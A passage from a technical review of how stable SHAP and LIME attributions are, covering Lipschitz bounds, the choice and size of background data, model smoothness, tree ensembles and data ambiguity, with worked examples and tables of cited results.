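$$M=\tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1})-\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. With two features and a correlation of 0.9, these are 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and 1/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.53, so $M$ is about 1.54. If $L$ and $B$ are both 1, conditional replacement raises the constant from 1 to about 4.1.

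This is only an upper bound, and in this example it is far too high. When the first feature rises by $\delta$, the conditional distribution of the second moves up by $0.9\delta$ and keeps its shape. Each hybrid therefore moves by $\sqrt{1+0.9^2}\,\delta\approx1.35\delta$, so the prediction changes by at most $1.35L\delta$. As the correlation approaches 1, $M$ grows without limit, but the bound from this argument rises only to $1.41L\delta$.

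Lin and colleagues attribute the infinite bound at a correlation of 1 to Pinsker's inequality, an approximation in their proof. But the total variation distance alone would be enough to make the bound infinite. With perfect correlation, the conditional distributions for two different inputs are two separate points, which do not overlap however close they are.

Conditional replacement can still amplify a change considerably when there are more features. Suppose two measurements have a correlation of 0.99, and a third feature is almost exactly their difference, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the first measurement rises by 0.01 and the second stays the same, the values that replace the third feature move by about 0.07.

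### Changes that follow or break a correlation

Lin and colleagues tested their results on a logistic regression with four features, two of them correlated. They changed 50 test inputs in random directions and recorded the largest change in the Shapley values at each distance. This change grew faster with conditional replacement than with the other two replacement methods, and faster still as the correlation increased.

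Random directions ignore the correlation between features, however. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and the two features are standardised and normal with a correlation of 0.9. The Shapley values are $(x_1,\,0)$ with marginal replacement and $(x_1-0.45x_2,\ 0.45x_2)$ with conditional replacement. The table gives the ratio of the change in these scores to the change in the input:

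| Change in the input | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Only $x_1$ changes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only $x_2$ changes | 0 | 0.64 |
| Both rise by the same amount | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Worst direction | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Conditional replacement is slightly less stable in the worst case but more stable when the two features rise together, as correlated features usually do. It could therefore look more stable in a test that uses realistic neighbours, even though its guarantee is weaker.

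### Realistic queries and changes to the model

The main argument for conditional replacement is that it keeps queries realistic. Marginal replacement can query the model on feature combinations that never occurred in its training data, where its predictions may be arbitrary. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics point out in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) that two models can agree on all realistic inputs and still have very different marginal Shapley values. They cite earlier work that used this weakness to hide a model's reliance on sensitive features such as race.

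Lin and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two logistic regressions, each using a different one of two features. The features were always equal in real data, so the models gave identical predictions on it. The models' Shapley values were almost the same with conditional replacement but could differ greatly with baseline or marginal replacement. When the researchers weakened the correlation between the features, the models' predictions differed on more real inputs and the advantage of conditional replacement shrank.

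Because of the same property, conditional replacement can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. In the example above, the second feature gets 0.45 at the input $(1,1)$. Taufiq and colleagues consider such scores misleading because they mix the model's behaviour with correlations in the data. People looking for faults in a model will probably want marginal replacement for this reason, but concern about manipulation is a reason to prefer conditional replacement.

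Querying the model on unrealistic inputs also affects stability under input changes. The constant $L$ describes the model's steepest slope anywhere, including regions without data. If a model is smooth on realistic inputs but steep elsewhere, marginal replacement can make the explanations of ordinary inputs change sharply. Conditional replacement mostly avoids the steep regions, so its explanations may be steadier in practice than the bounds suggest.

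When SHAP replaces removed features with values from their conditional distribution, that distribution usually has to be estimated. Sengupta and colleagues say that, to meet their stability conditions with this kind of replacement, SHAP needs a smooth model, conditional densities that change continuously, and a stable method of estimating those densities. Some estimation methods are not stable. For example, if a decision tree groups similar people to estimate the distribution, the replacement values change suddenly when an input crosses one of the tree's splits, much as LIME's samples do at a bin edge.

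Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It fills in values as marginal replacement does, then discards the combinations that a classifier labels unrealistic. This protects the scores against changes to the model outside the data and makes them less sensitive to correlations. But the remaining combinations depend on the input, so the guarantee of a constant no larger than $L$ no longer applies. If the classifier only outputs yes or no, the average can also jump when a small change in the input makes one more combination unrealistic.

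### Sharing or redrawing the background data

With marginal replacement, the effect of the background data on stability depends mainly on whether both inputs use the same background. The guarantee of $L$ holds for any fixed background, even a single row, because both inputs get the same replacement values and the background adds no difference of its own.

The choice of background data affects how fast SHAP scores change with the input. In the earlier example, the model $2x_1+x_1x_2$ with input $(2,3)$ and background row $(1,1)$ had Shapley values of $(4,3)$. With the row $(1,5)$ instead, the values are $(6,-3)$. Moving the input to $(2.1,3)$ gives a ratio of score change to input change of 4.1 with the first row and 6.1 with the second. If the first input uses $(1,1)$ and its neighbour uses $(1,5)$, the ratio is 66, mostly because of the change of background.

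In practice, backgrounds have many rows, and the Shapley values are averaged over those rows. Redrawing the background at random adds noise with variance inversely proportional to the number of rows. Like the noise from sampling feature subsets, it can dominate the ratio at small distances. Baseline replacement doesn't add this noise because it draws no samples. In the logistic regression test, Lin and colleagues found less of this noise with conditional than with marginal replacement, probably because the conditional values vary less. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, the conditional variance is 19% of the marginal variance.

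### How many background rows are enough

In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how much SHAP explanations vary with the random choice of background data. They used a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. At each background size they tested, from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random backgrounds and explained the same 13,476 admissions with each one, using DeepExplainer, a SHAP procedure for neural networks.

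| Measure | 100 rows | 500 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the size of the age score, summed over admissions | 153.31 | 22.16 | 11.21 |
| Variance of the size of the heart-rate score, summed over admissions | 26.71 | 8.85 | 5.20 |
| Agreement on the exact order of features (0 to 1) | 0.432 | 0.557 | 0.644 |
| Agreement on which quarter of the ranking a feature is in (0 to 1) | 0.868 | 0.904 | 0.924 |

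Across all features, the variance fell about 13-fold between 100 and 1,000 rows, close to the tenfold fall expected from random sampling. The exact order of the features was still unreliable at 1,000 rows, especially in the middle of the ranking. These rankings combine the scores of all admissions, which should average out some of the noise, so rankings for individual patients may be less stable. The study covers only one dataset and one model.

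*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compares KernelSHAP explanations of a neural network's individual predictions on a credit dataset with 10 features, using five random backgrounds. With 100 rows in each background, a size the SHAP documentation suggests, the top three features differed in 49% of comparisons. With 1,600 rows, they still differed in 19%. KernelSHAP's budget was large enough to evaluate every subset of the 10 features, so most of this disagreement should come from the background.

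The scores changed much less than the rankings. Across five types of model, the average distance between an explanation that used 100 random rows as the background and one that used the full training data was between 0.006 and 0.010. Replacing one background with another drawn independently would therefore typically change the attribution by about 0.01, which greatly affects the Lipschitz ratio only when the inputs are very close together.

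Using all the training data removes this source of noise. On a diabetes dataset with 313 training rows, the disagreement fell to almost zero. On a German credit dataset with 16 features, the top three features for the two neural networks still differed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons, because KernelSHAP was still sampling feature subsets.

The same study tested conditional replacement on the diabetes data. Repeated runs gave the same top three features in 83.9% of comparisons, compared with 77.0% for marginal replacement. The conditional method used 1,000 random samples and the marginal method 100 background rows, so the difference does not show that conditional replacement is inherently less noisy.

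*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) compares six explainers on time series, using 10 different backgrounds to explain one input from each of four datasets. KernelSHAP was the most sensitive to the change of background, but one input per dataset is too few to tell how large the effect usually is.

### Choosing the background rows

Using the full training data to replace removed features often takes too much computation, because the amount grows in proportion to the number of rows. Baniecki and colleagues instead use a technique called kernel thinning to choose a small set of rows that represents the whole dataset better than a random sample does. On four datasets from the OpenXAI benchmark, this reduced KernelSHAP's average error by 38% to 40%, measured against explanations based on the full validation data. The error also varied about half as much between repeats.

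But the leading features can still change. On the 10-feature credit dataset, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports that the top feature differed in 32.0% of comparisons with kernel thinning, compared with 42.9% with random rows. On the two smaller datasets, kernel thinning did slightly worse than random sampling.

K-means clustering, which summarises the data as the centres of groups of similar rows, gave much more consistent results between runs than random rows did. However, its explanations were further from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random rows. The cluster centres define a different background distribution from the full data, so KernelSHAP consistently estimates different Shapley values.

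*RelShap* (2026) reports that choosing between the training data and the full dataset as the background makes a negligible difference when their distributions match. A skewed or deliberately manipulated background, however, can distort the scores substantially. A stability test may not detect this distortion if it uses the same background for both inputs, because both explanations are then distorted in nearly the same way.

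## The case that the model causes the instability

An explainer describes a model, so if the model behaves differently at two nearby inputs, accurate explanations of that behavior must differ too. On this view, much of the instability of LIME and SHAP reflects real unevenness in the model, and the way to get steadier explanations is to train a smoother model. The argument is strongest for SHAP, where part of it follows from the definition of the scores.

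### What SHAP's sum rule implies

The SHAP values for an input add up to the model's prediction minus its average prediction over the background data. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that the values can therefore be stable only if the model is. If moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes each of the $d$ values by at most $\varepsilon$, the prediction changes by at most $d\varepsilon$.

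The same reasoning gives a minimum for the Lipschitz ratio. The change in the prediction is the sum of the changes in the scores, and the sum of $d$ numbers is never more than $\sqrt d$ times the length of the vector they form. If both inputs use the same background data, then

$$\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\cdot\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2}$$

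Suppose a model with 12 features gives two patients risks that differ by 0.5, although the patients are only 0.01 apart. The model's output changes 50 times as much as its input, so the exact SHAP values must change at least 50/√12, or about 14, times as much as the input. Drawing more samples can't reduce the change in the exact values.

Günther and colleagues illustrate the problem using a model that predicts heart disease. They plotted the SHAP scores for age in one patient and the 50 most similar patients. Some scores were positive and others negative, even among patients of almost the same age.

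However, scores can change even when the prediction does not. For example, the model $f=x_1-x_2$ has SHAP values $(x_1,-x_2)$ when zeros replace removed features. Raising both features by 0.1 leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the first score by 0.1 and lowers the second by the same amount. The best-known examples of instability, such as the noisy digit from 2018, involve inputs with almost identical predictions. Tracing those cases to the model requires examining its outputs on all the hybrid inputs that SHAP queries, which combine some values from the input with replacements for the rest.

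### Astuteness and probabilistic Lipschitzness

A model's Lipschitz constant depends on its single steepest place, and for a large neural network it is hard to calculate. Khan and colleagues therefore work with probabilities. In their definition, a model is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant $L$ if two random inputs within a distance $r$ of each other satisfy

$$\Pr\bigl[\,|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\ \big|\ \lVert x-x'\rVert\le r\,\bigr]\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

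The model may break the limit, but only for a share $\alpha$ of nearby pairs. Astuteness applies the same test to the explainer:

$$A_{r,\lambda}=\Pr\bigl[\,\lVert E(x)-E(x')\rVert\le\lambda\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\ \big|\ \lVert x-x'\rVert\le r\,\bigr]$$

If 950 out of 1,000 nearby pairs have a ratio of explanation change to input change of 5 or less, the astuteness at $\lambda=5$ is 0.95. The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest such ratio among an input's neighbours, so an explainer with an astuteness of 0.99 can still have a very large estimate at a few inputs.

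### The upper bound for SHAP

Let the model have Lipschitz constant $L$ everywhere, and let $\delta$ be the distance between $x$ and $x'$. Write $v_x(S)$ for the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$, and $w_S$ for the Shapley weights. The change in the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')=\sum_{S}w_S\Bigl\{\bigl[v_x(S\cup\{i\})-v_{x'}(S\cup\{i\})\bigr]-\bigl[v_x(S)-v_{x'}(S)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

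The bound takes three steps:

1. Both inputs share the same replacement values, so their hybrids are never further apart than the inputs themselves. Each square bracket is therefore at most $L\delta$ in size.
2. The weights add up to 1, so the score changes by at most $2L\delta$.
3. There are $d$ such scores, so the length of the whole change is at most $\sqrt d$ times as large.

This gives

$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2\le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2$$

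With 12 features, the constant is about $6.9L$. Khan and colleagues prove the same bound for explainers that remove one feature at a time. The bound is half as large for RISE, which scores a feature by the average prediction when that feature is present.

They also extend the SHAP result to models that break the limit for a share $\alpha$ of pairs. SHAP's astuteness at $\lambda=2\sqrt d\,L$ is then at least $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is no smaller than $\alpha$ because hybrids may break the limit more often than real inputs do. This version is less secure because its proof takes a probability that holds for a typical hybrid and applies it to the worst one, and with 12 features each input has 4,096 hybrids. The problem does not arise when $\alpha$ is zero.

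### A removal factor times a summary factor

Lin and colleagues generalise the bound to a whole family of explainers that remove features and summarise what happens:

$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2\le g\cdot h\cdot\lVert x-x'\rVert_2$$

The removal factor $g$ equals the model's constant $L$ when fixed or marginal values replace the removed features, and is larger with conditional replacement. The summary factor $h$ depends on how the explainer combines predictions into scores. For each feature, the Shapley value gives positive weights that sum to 1 to the subsets containing the feature, and negative weights that sum to −1 to the other subsets. The absolute weights therefore sum to 2, so $h=2\sqrt d$.

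Lin and colleagues prove that $h$ is exactly $2\sqrt d$ for every linear summary that keeps each score between the feature's smallest and largest contribution to any subset, so switching to another summary of this kind cannot lower it. RISE's factor is lower, at $\sqrt d$, because it reports average predictions instead of contributions. For explainers that do report contributions, this guarantee can improve only through the removal factor, which cannot fall below $L$ under any of the three replacement methods. From this they conclude that the robustness of an attribution "in some sense reduces to model robustness".

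An upper bound limits how unstable the scores can be, but it does not determine how unstable they are. Even if the model changes at its maximum rate between two inputs, the sum rule and the upper bound together only show that SHAP's ratio is between $L/\sqrt d$ and $2\sqrt d\,L$. These limits differ by a factor of $2d$, or 24 for a model with 12 features.

#### When SHAP is more sensitive than the model

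SHAP can amplify a change in the model only if the features interact. Günther and colleagues note that in an additive model, which sums functions of one feature each, each feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature. SHAP's ratio therefore never exceeds $L$ in such a model.

When two features interact, SHAP scores can change by more than $L$ times the change in the input, where $L$ is the model's Lipschitz constant. Let $\delta$ be the length of the input change, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the changes in the model's value when SHAP keeps only the first feature, only the second, or both. The scores change by $(c+a-b)/2$ and $(c+b-a)/2$, and the squared length of that change is $\tfrac12\bigl(c^2+(a-b)^2\bigr)$. Since $|c|$ is at most $L\delta$ and $|a-b|$ is at most $\sqrt2\,L\delta$, the largest possible ratio of score change to input change is $\sqrt{1.5}\,L$, or about $1.22L$, compared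 with the general two-feature bound of $2.83L$.

#### A bound that assumes a stable explainer

Sengupta and colleagues give a simpler bound for their 2026 reliability metric. The metric takes the average change in the explanation under small random noise, called the drift $\Delta$, and converts it to a score of $1/(1+\Delta)$, so that 1 means perfect stability. If the noise has size at most $\epsilon$, then

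$$\Delta\le L_E\,L_f\,\epsilon$$

where $L_f$ is the model's local Lipschitz constant and $L_E$ limits how fast the explanation can change with the model's output. If $L_E=2$, $L_f=3$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the drift is at most 0.6 and the score is at least 0.625.

The bound treats the explanation as a function of the prediction alone, but SHAP scores can change while the prediction stays the same. This happened in the example $f=x_1-x_2$, so no finite $L_E$ exists even for this very smooth linear model. The bound also assumes a stable explainer, whereas Khan and Lin prove stability from how SHAP works. Sengupta and colleagues' drift figures are little help in testing the bound. One of their SHAP entries, for drift between model versions, is negative, which their definition rules out.

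### How loose the bounds are

The bounds are far above the true values even for simple models. A linear model of 12 features, each with a coefficient of 1, has a Lipschitz constant of √12, so the bound is 2 × √12 × √12 = 24, but the true maximum ratio is 1. For the model $2x_1+x_1x_2$ with input $(2,3)$ and background row $(1,1)$, the steepest slope in the region that SHAP queries is about 5.4, so the bound is about 15, but the true maximum ratio at that input is 4.2.

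Some of the excess comes from the first step of the proof, which bounds every hybrid's movement by the full distance $\delta$. On average, the subsets in the Shapley formula contain only half of the other features, so most hybrids move less. Using that average instead of the maximum lowers the constant by about 30%, from $2\sqrt d\,L$ to $\sqrt{2d}\,L$.

Khan and colleagues measured the gap on real classifiers. They estimated each model's probabilistic Lipschitzness from pairs of data points, used the theorem to predict a minimum astuteness, and compared it with SHAP's observed astuteness. The table shows both, averaged over a range of $\lambda$, with the predicted minimum in brackets. The first two datasets are simulated, and Telescope contains simulated recordings of gamma rays.

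| Dataset | Linear classifier | Two-layer network | Four-layer network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange skin | 0.994 (0.950) | 0.954 (0.369) | 0.969 (0.480) | 0.945 (0.184) |
| Nonlinear additive | 0.972 (0.520) | 0.978 (0.618) | 0.981 (0.696) | 0.971 (0.229) |
| Telescope | 0.980 (0.756) | 0.962 (0.637) | 0.955 (0.610) | 0.969 (0.467) |

On all seven datasets, the observed value for SHAP was at least the predicted minimum, as the theory requires, and the gap between the two ranged from 0.04 to 0.76. The predictions also ranked the four classifiers correctly on the two simulated datasets at the top, where smoother models had steadier explanations, but not on Telescope.

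The differences in observed astuteness are small, though, and the test was lenient. Khan and colleagues set the radius $r$ to the median distance between training points, so about half of all pairs counted as near. The results therefore provide little evidence about nearly identical inputs.

The smallest gap, in the orange skin data, may also be due to the linear classifier's failure to learn the task. The label depends on the squares of four features, a relationship that a linear classifier can't represent. The classifier probably learned to give nearly every input the same prediction, and its explanations hardly changed because it hardly used its inputs.

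Lin and colleagues say their bounds are overly conservative in many cases because the bounds rely on the model's steepest slope anywhere. They suggest that local bounds, valid for a particular size of input change, could be tighter.

### Training smoother models

If the model causes the instability, making it smoother should make the explanations steadier. Both teams tested this by training neural networks with different degrees of smoothness.

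#### Lipschitz constraints

Khan and colleagues trained a four-layer network on each dataset once with a strict limit on its Lipschitz constant, once with a mild limit and once with no limit. After every update, the training procedure scales back the weights of any layer that exceeds the limit. Astuteness reached 1 at a smaller $\lambda$ when the network was more tightly constrained. The same was true of RISE and of CXPlain, an explainer that removes one feature at a time.

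The strict limit had a large cost in accuracy:

| Test accuracy | Strict limit | Mild limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 80.9% | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 32.8% | 49.1% | 49.7% |

The mild limit cost less than one percentage point on either dataset, so some extra stability may be nearly free.

However, astuteness can improve without any real change in the explanation. Halving a model's output halves its Lipschitz constant and all its SHAP values, so more pairs pass the test at a given $\lambda$, but each feature keeps the same share of the total. A Lipschitz constraint tends to flatten a model's output, and these results don't show how much of the improvement came from smaller attributions.

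#### Weight decay

Lin and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by using weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights. Multiplying the sizes of the layers' weights together gives an upper limit on a network's Lipschitz constant, so weight decay encourages a smaller constant.

One experiment used fully connected networks trained on the wine quality data (4,898 white wines with 11 features) with five levels of weight decay. It measured how far the Shapley values moved when random changes of four sizes were added to each of 500 test wines. More weight decay led to smaller movements at every size of change and for all three ways of replacing removed features. Test accuracy differed little between the networks.

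Lin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the model matters. They evaluated all 2,048 subsets of the 11 features, so there was no noise from sampling subsets, and baseline replacement added none from the background. In that condition only the model differed between the networks, and the explanations still became steadier as weight decay increased.

The result also held for convolutional networks on MNIST, with patches of four by four pixels as features and Shapley values computed from 10,000 random subsets. Larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes of ImageNet photographs showed similar trends, although heavy weight decay reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis on the wine and digit data using correlations between the attributions, which ignore their overall size, and found similar results, so smaller scores alone can't explain the improvement.

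### Trees and other models made of steps

The bounds require a finite Lipschitz constant. Most neural networks have one, but decision trees, random forests and boosted trees don't, because their predictions jump at thresholds. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the random forests in the 2018 UCI experiments. The sum rule still applies to them, so their SHAP values must jump when their predictions do.

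#### A single threshold

Take the simplest possible tree, with

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1>0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a share $p$ of the background rows have $x_1$ above 0.5, the average prediction is $p$. With marginal replacement, the score of $x_1$ is $1-p$ above the threshold and $-p$ below it, and all other features score zero. The score of $x_1$ therefore jumps by 1 at the threshold, as the prediction does. Conditional replacement may spread the jump over several correlated features, but the scores must still change by 1 in total.

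As in the earlier forest example, the ratio grows without limit as two inputs on either side of the threshold move closer together. The same tree looks much more stable under probabilistic Lipschitzness. If the only feature, $x_1$, is uniform between 0 and 1, only about 1.3% of pairs within 0.1 of each other exceed a limit of $L=20$. SHAP's astuteness at $\lambda=20$ is therefore about 98.7%. Most people would never notice the jump, but a search for the worst neighbour, like the one in 2018, could easily find it.

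#### Jumps without a change in the prediction

Pala and García-Cuesta (2024), in *Combination of Weak Learners eXplanations to Improve Random Forest eXplicability Robustness*, write that a tree divides the inputs into regions where the SHAP values are constant, so two inputs that follow the same branch always receive the same values. This isn't quite right, because SHAP also runs the tree on hybrids that mix the input's features with background data, and those can follow other branches.

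Suppose a tree approves anyone with an income above 50,000, and approves people with lower incomes only if their savings exceed 30,000. The background is one rejected person with an income of 20,000 and savings of 10,000. Two applicants each earn 80,000, so the tree approves both on income alone.

| Applicant's savings | Prediction | Income score | Savings score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29,900 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
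| 30,100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second applicant would have qualified on savings even with a low income, so the two features share the credit. SHAP describes the tree accurately in both cases, yet the scores change sharply while the prediction and the branch stay the same. A model's stepped structure can therefore make an accurate explainer look unstable. With a larger background dataset, the jump is smaller, and its size is proportional to the share of rows with low incomes.

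#### Averaging many trees

SHAP values are linear in the model's output, so a forest's attribution is the average of its trees' attributions. A jump of 1 in one tree out of 100 therefore moves the forest's score by only 0.01.

To see the effect, give 100 trees one threshold each on $x_1$, spaced evenly from 0.401 to 0.599. The table compares the largest SHAP ratio for this forest with that for the single tree above:

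| Distance between the inputs | Single tree | Forest of 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100 |

Down to a distance of 0.01, the forest behaves like a smooth ramp with a slope of 5. Below the 0.002 gap between thresholds, the individual steps dominate again, and the ratio grows without limit as the distance shrinks. Averaging therefore makes a forest's explanations much steadier for most practical purposes but doesn't give the forest a finite Lipschitz constant.

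Pala and García-Cuesta compared single trees with forests on four small datasets. They considered the maximum ratio misleading, since it diverges near any threshold, and used an average over 10,000 neighbours instead. The features ran from 0 to 1, and each neighbour differed from the input by at most 0.01 per feature and had the same predicted class. Lower values mean steadier SHAP explanations:

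| Dataset | Test inputs | Single tree: mean (standard deviation) | Forest: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 18 | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.55 (0.51) |
| Glass | 22 | 1.89 (1.78) | 1.75 (1.87) |
| Seeds | 21 | 0.65 (2.02) | 0.77 (0.72) |
| Banknotes | 138 | 1.75 (3.32) | 1.58 (1.57) |

The forests had a slightly lower mean on two datasets and a higher one on the other two. A forest replaces a few large jumps with many small ones, and unless these go in opposite directions, the total change over a neighbourhood stays about the same. Averaging should reduce the difference between inputs far from any threshold and inputs close to one. The standard deviation did fall by at least half on seeds and banknotes, but not on glass. The single tree for the wine data scored zero because none of the changes to the 18 test wines crossed a threshold that affected the result.

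Their proposed remedy averages the SHAP values of only the trees that agree with the forest's decision. It lowered the mean for the forest on all four datasets, for example from 1.75 to 1.27 on glass. But the result no longer describes the whole forest, and the set of trees it describes changes whenever a tree switches its vote.

*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) reports a clearer advantage for forests on the HELOC credit data, where their LIME and SHAP explanations were generally much more stable than those of single trees. The paper suggests averaging as the reason. However, the experiment compared explanations before and after retraining the models on slightly noisy data, rather than changing the inputs to a fixed model.

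Boosting benefits less from this effect because it adds the trees' outputs instead of averaging them. It multiplies each tree's output by a learning rate, such as 0.1, which reduces a jump of 1 to 0.1. Adding more trees doesn't shrink that jump further.

#### Very deep trees

A deep enough tree can have such small regions that an explanation at one input reveals nothing about nearby inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that SHAP explanations provide no information about the behaviour of trees of unlimited depth, or of additive models built from such trees. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in an additive model, so the roughness of the component functions is enough to cause this failure without interactions. The proof relies on unlimited depth, so it does not apply to the shallow trees that many forests and boosted models use.

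### Why the guarantee does not extend to LIME's default settings

LIME's bins can make its explanations unstable even when the model is smooth, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example, the score changed sign at a bin edge even though the model was linear. Lin and colleagues found that weight decay made LIME's attributions more stable, but they treated LIME as a method that removes features, without bins.

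A jump in the model's output forces a jump in SHAP's scores, but not in those of continuous LIME, the version without bins, because its average explanation changes smoothly even for a random forest. Whether a faithful explanation must change wherever the model does depends on whether it is supposed to describe the prediction at one exact point or the trend around that point.

### Instability where the data is ambiguous

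If the model causes the instability, explanations should be least stable where its predictions change fastest, which is often where the classes overlap. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether SHAP is less stable in such regions. They measured aleatoric uncertainty, the ambiguity that arises because similar cases in the data have different outcomes, and correlated it with SHAP's local Lipschitz estimate on ten UCI datasets.

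The model was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the classes of the seven most similar training examples. Its predicted probabilities change in steps of one-seventh, so, like a tree, it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Where the classes mix, a tiny change in the input can replace a neighbour from one class with a neighbour from another and shift the predicted probabilities by one-seventh. Deep inside one class, all seven neighbours belong to that class, so replacing one with another from the same class doesn't change the prediction.

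Zhu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in three ways, which gave 30 correlations between uncertainty and instability. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.68, and 27 were positive. After the researchers excluded the 30% of inputs for which the model had the least relevant training data, 29 were positive. One of the three estimates came from a separate random forest and was positively correlated with instability on every dataset, at 0.14 to 0.56. This suggests that the pattern reflects the data and not just how one classifier counts its neighbours.

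The correlations are mostly moderate, so ambiguity is at best a rough warning sign. Each Lipschitz estimate used only 30 random neighbours within a radius of 0.1, so it can easily miss a jump. If SHAP estimated its scores from random subsets, sampling noise may also contribute, because such estimates vary more where the model's predictions on the hybrids vary more.

Zhu and colleagues recommend giving people SHAP scores only where ambiguity is low. Where it is high, they would offer a counterfactual, which is a similar real example from a different class. Counterfactuals tend to be closer to the input in ambiguous regions, so they describe smaller changes that a person might be able to make.

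## How much each cause contributes

Random draws, the neighbourhood and the model can each make an explanation change between two similar inputs. To measure one of them, an experimenter has to keep the other two the same. Four comparisons help with this:

- **Repeat runs:** explain one input several times with new random draws.
- **Shared draws:** explain two neighbouring inputs with the same random draws.
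- **A different neighbourhood:** explain both inputs again, with the model unchanged.
- **A smoother model:** explain both inputs again, with the explainer unchanged.

### An example with a constant prediction

One small example can illustrate all four causes. The model returns the larger of two features, $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, and the inputs are $(1,\,0.99)$ and $(0.99,\,1)$. The inputs are about 0.014 apart, and the prediction is 1 for both. They lie on opposite sides of the line $x_1=x_2$, where the model has a kink. The prediction depends only on $x_1$ on the first input's side of the line and only on $x_2$ on the second input's side.

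Suppose SHAP replaces removed features with zeros. At $(1,\,0.99)$ the first feature adds 1 if it joins first and 0.01 if it joins second, so its score is 0.505. The second feature's score is 0.495. At $(0.99,\,1)$ the two scores swap. Each feature and each score changes by 0.01, so the top feature switches even though the ratio of explanation change to input change is low, at exactly 1.

Continuous LIME's mean score is the average slope of the model over normally distributed samples around the input. For this model, that is the probability that the feature is the larger of the two in a random sample:

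$$m_1(x)=\Phi\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),\qquad m_2(x)=1-m_1(x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the samples, which sets the width of the neighbourhood, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a width of 0.1, the scores are 0.528 and 0.472 for the first input and swap for the second, which gives a ratio of about 5.6. At a width of 0.01, the scores for the first input are 0.760 and 0.240, and the ratio is about 52.

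### Repeat runs on one input

Suppose each LIME score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, as happens for this model with about 900 samples per explanation. By the variance identity, this noise alone makes the attributions of the two inputs differ by about 0.04, a ratio of about 2.8. An experimenter can estimate this figure from repeat runs without knowing the correct scores.

The squares of the two ratios add up. At a width of 0.1, the ratio is 5.6 for the mean explanation and 2.8 for the noise, so the typical total is $\sqrt{5.6^2+2.8^2}\approx6.3$, and noise makes up 20% of its square. At a width of 1, the mean explanation's ratio is 0.56, and the same noise makes up 96%. At a width of 0.01, noise makes up 0.3%.

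Repeat runs measure only sampling noise, so they can't show whether the rest of the change comes from the neighbourhood or the model. An explainer without sampling noise can still be unstable. In this example, SHAP has no sampling noise because it evaluates every subset of the two features against a fixed baseline, but its top feature still switches.

### The same random draws for both inputs

If both inputs use the same draws, much of the noise cancels, and a single pair of runs is enough to show the change in the mean explanation. In the example, with 900 samples and a width of 0.1, sharing the draws reduces the noise ratio from 2.8 to about 0.2.

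The cancellation is weaker in a narrow neighbourhood. At a width of 0.1, the altered copies of both inputs fall on the same side of the kink in 94% of draws, where the model responds to them in the same way. At a width of 0.01, this happens in only 48% of draws, and the noise that remains after cancellation is still equivalent to a ratio of about 1.4.

Using the same random samples to explain the original and changed inputs does not show why the mean explanation changed. It also makes explanations look more stable than they will to users whose software draws new samples each time.

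### A different neighbourhood

Reducing the width of continuous LIME alone from 1 to 0.01 raises the example's ratio from 0.56 to 52. As the width approaches zero, the scores approach the model's exact slopes, $(1,0)$ at one input and $(0,1)$ at the other, and the ratio approaches 100. In SHAP, replacing removed features with ones instead of zeros makes every query return 1, so all the scores are zero at both inputs and the ratio falls from 1 to 0.

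The neighbourhood causes these differences, but their size is specific to this model. For a linear model, continuous LIME would return the same slopes at every width. Changing the neighbourhood also changes what the scores describe. At a width of 1, they show that both features matter about equally across a broad region, and at 0.01 they show which feature matters close to the input.

Comparing different explainers is a poor way to measure how much each cause contributes. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, for example, LIME and SHAP were less robust than DeepLIFT, but this could be due to the random sampling, the neighbourhood or the meaning of the scores, because all three differ.

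### A smoother model

To test the effect of the model, we can round off the kink with a smoothed maximum:

$$f_t(x_1,x_2)=t\,\ln\left(e^{x_1/t}+e^{x_2/t}\right)$$

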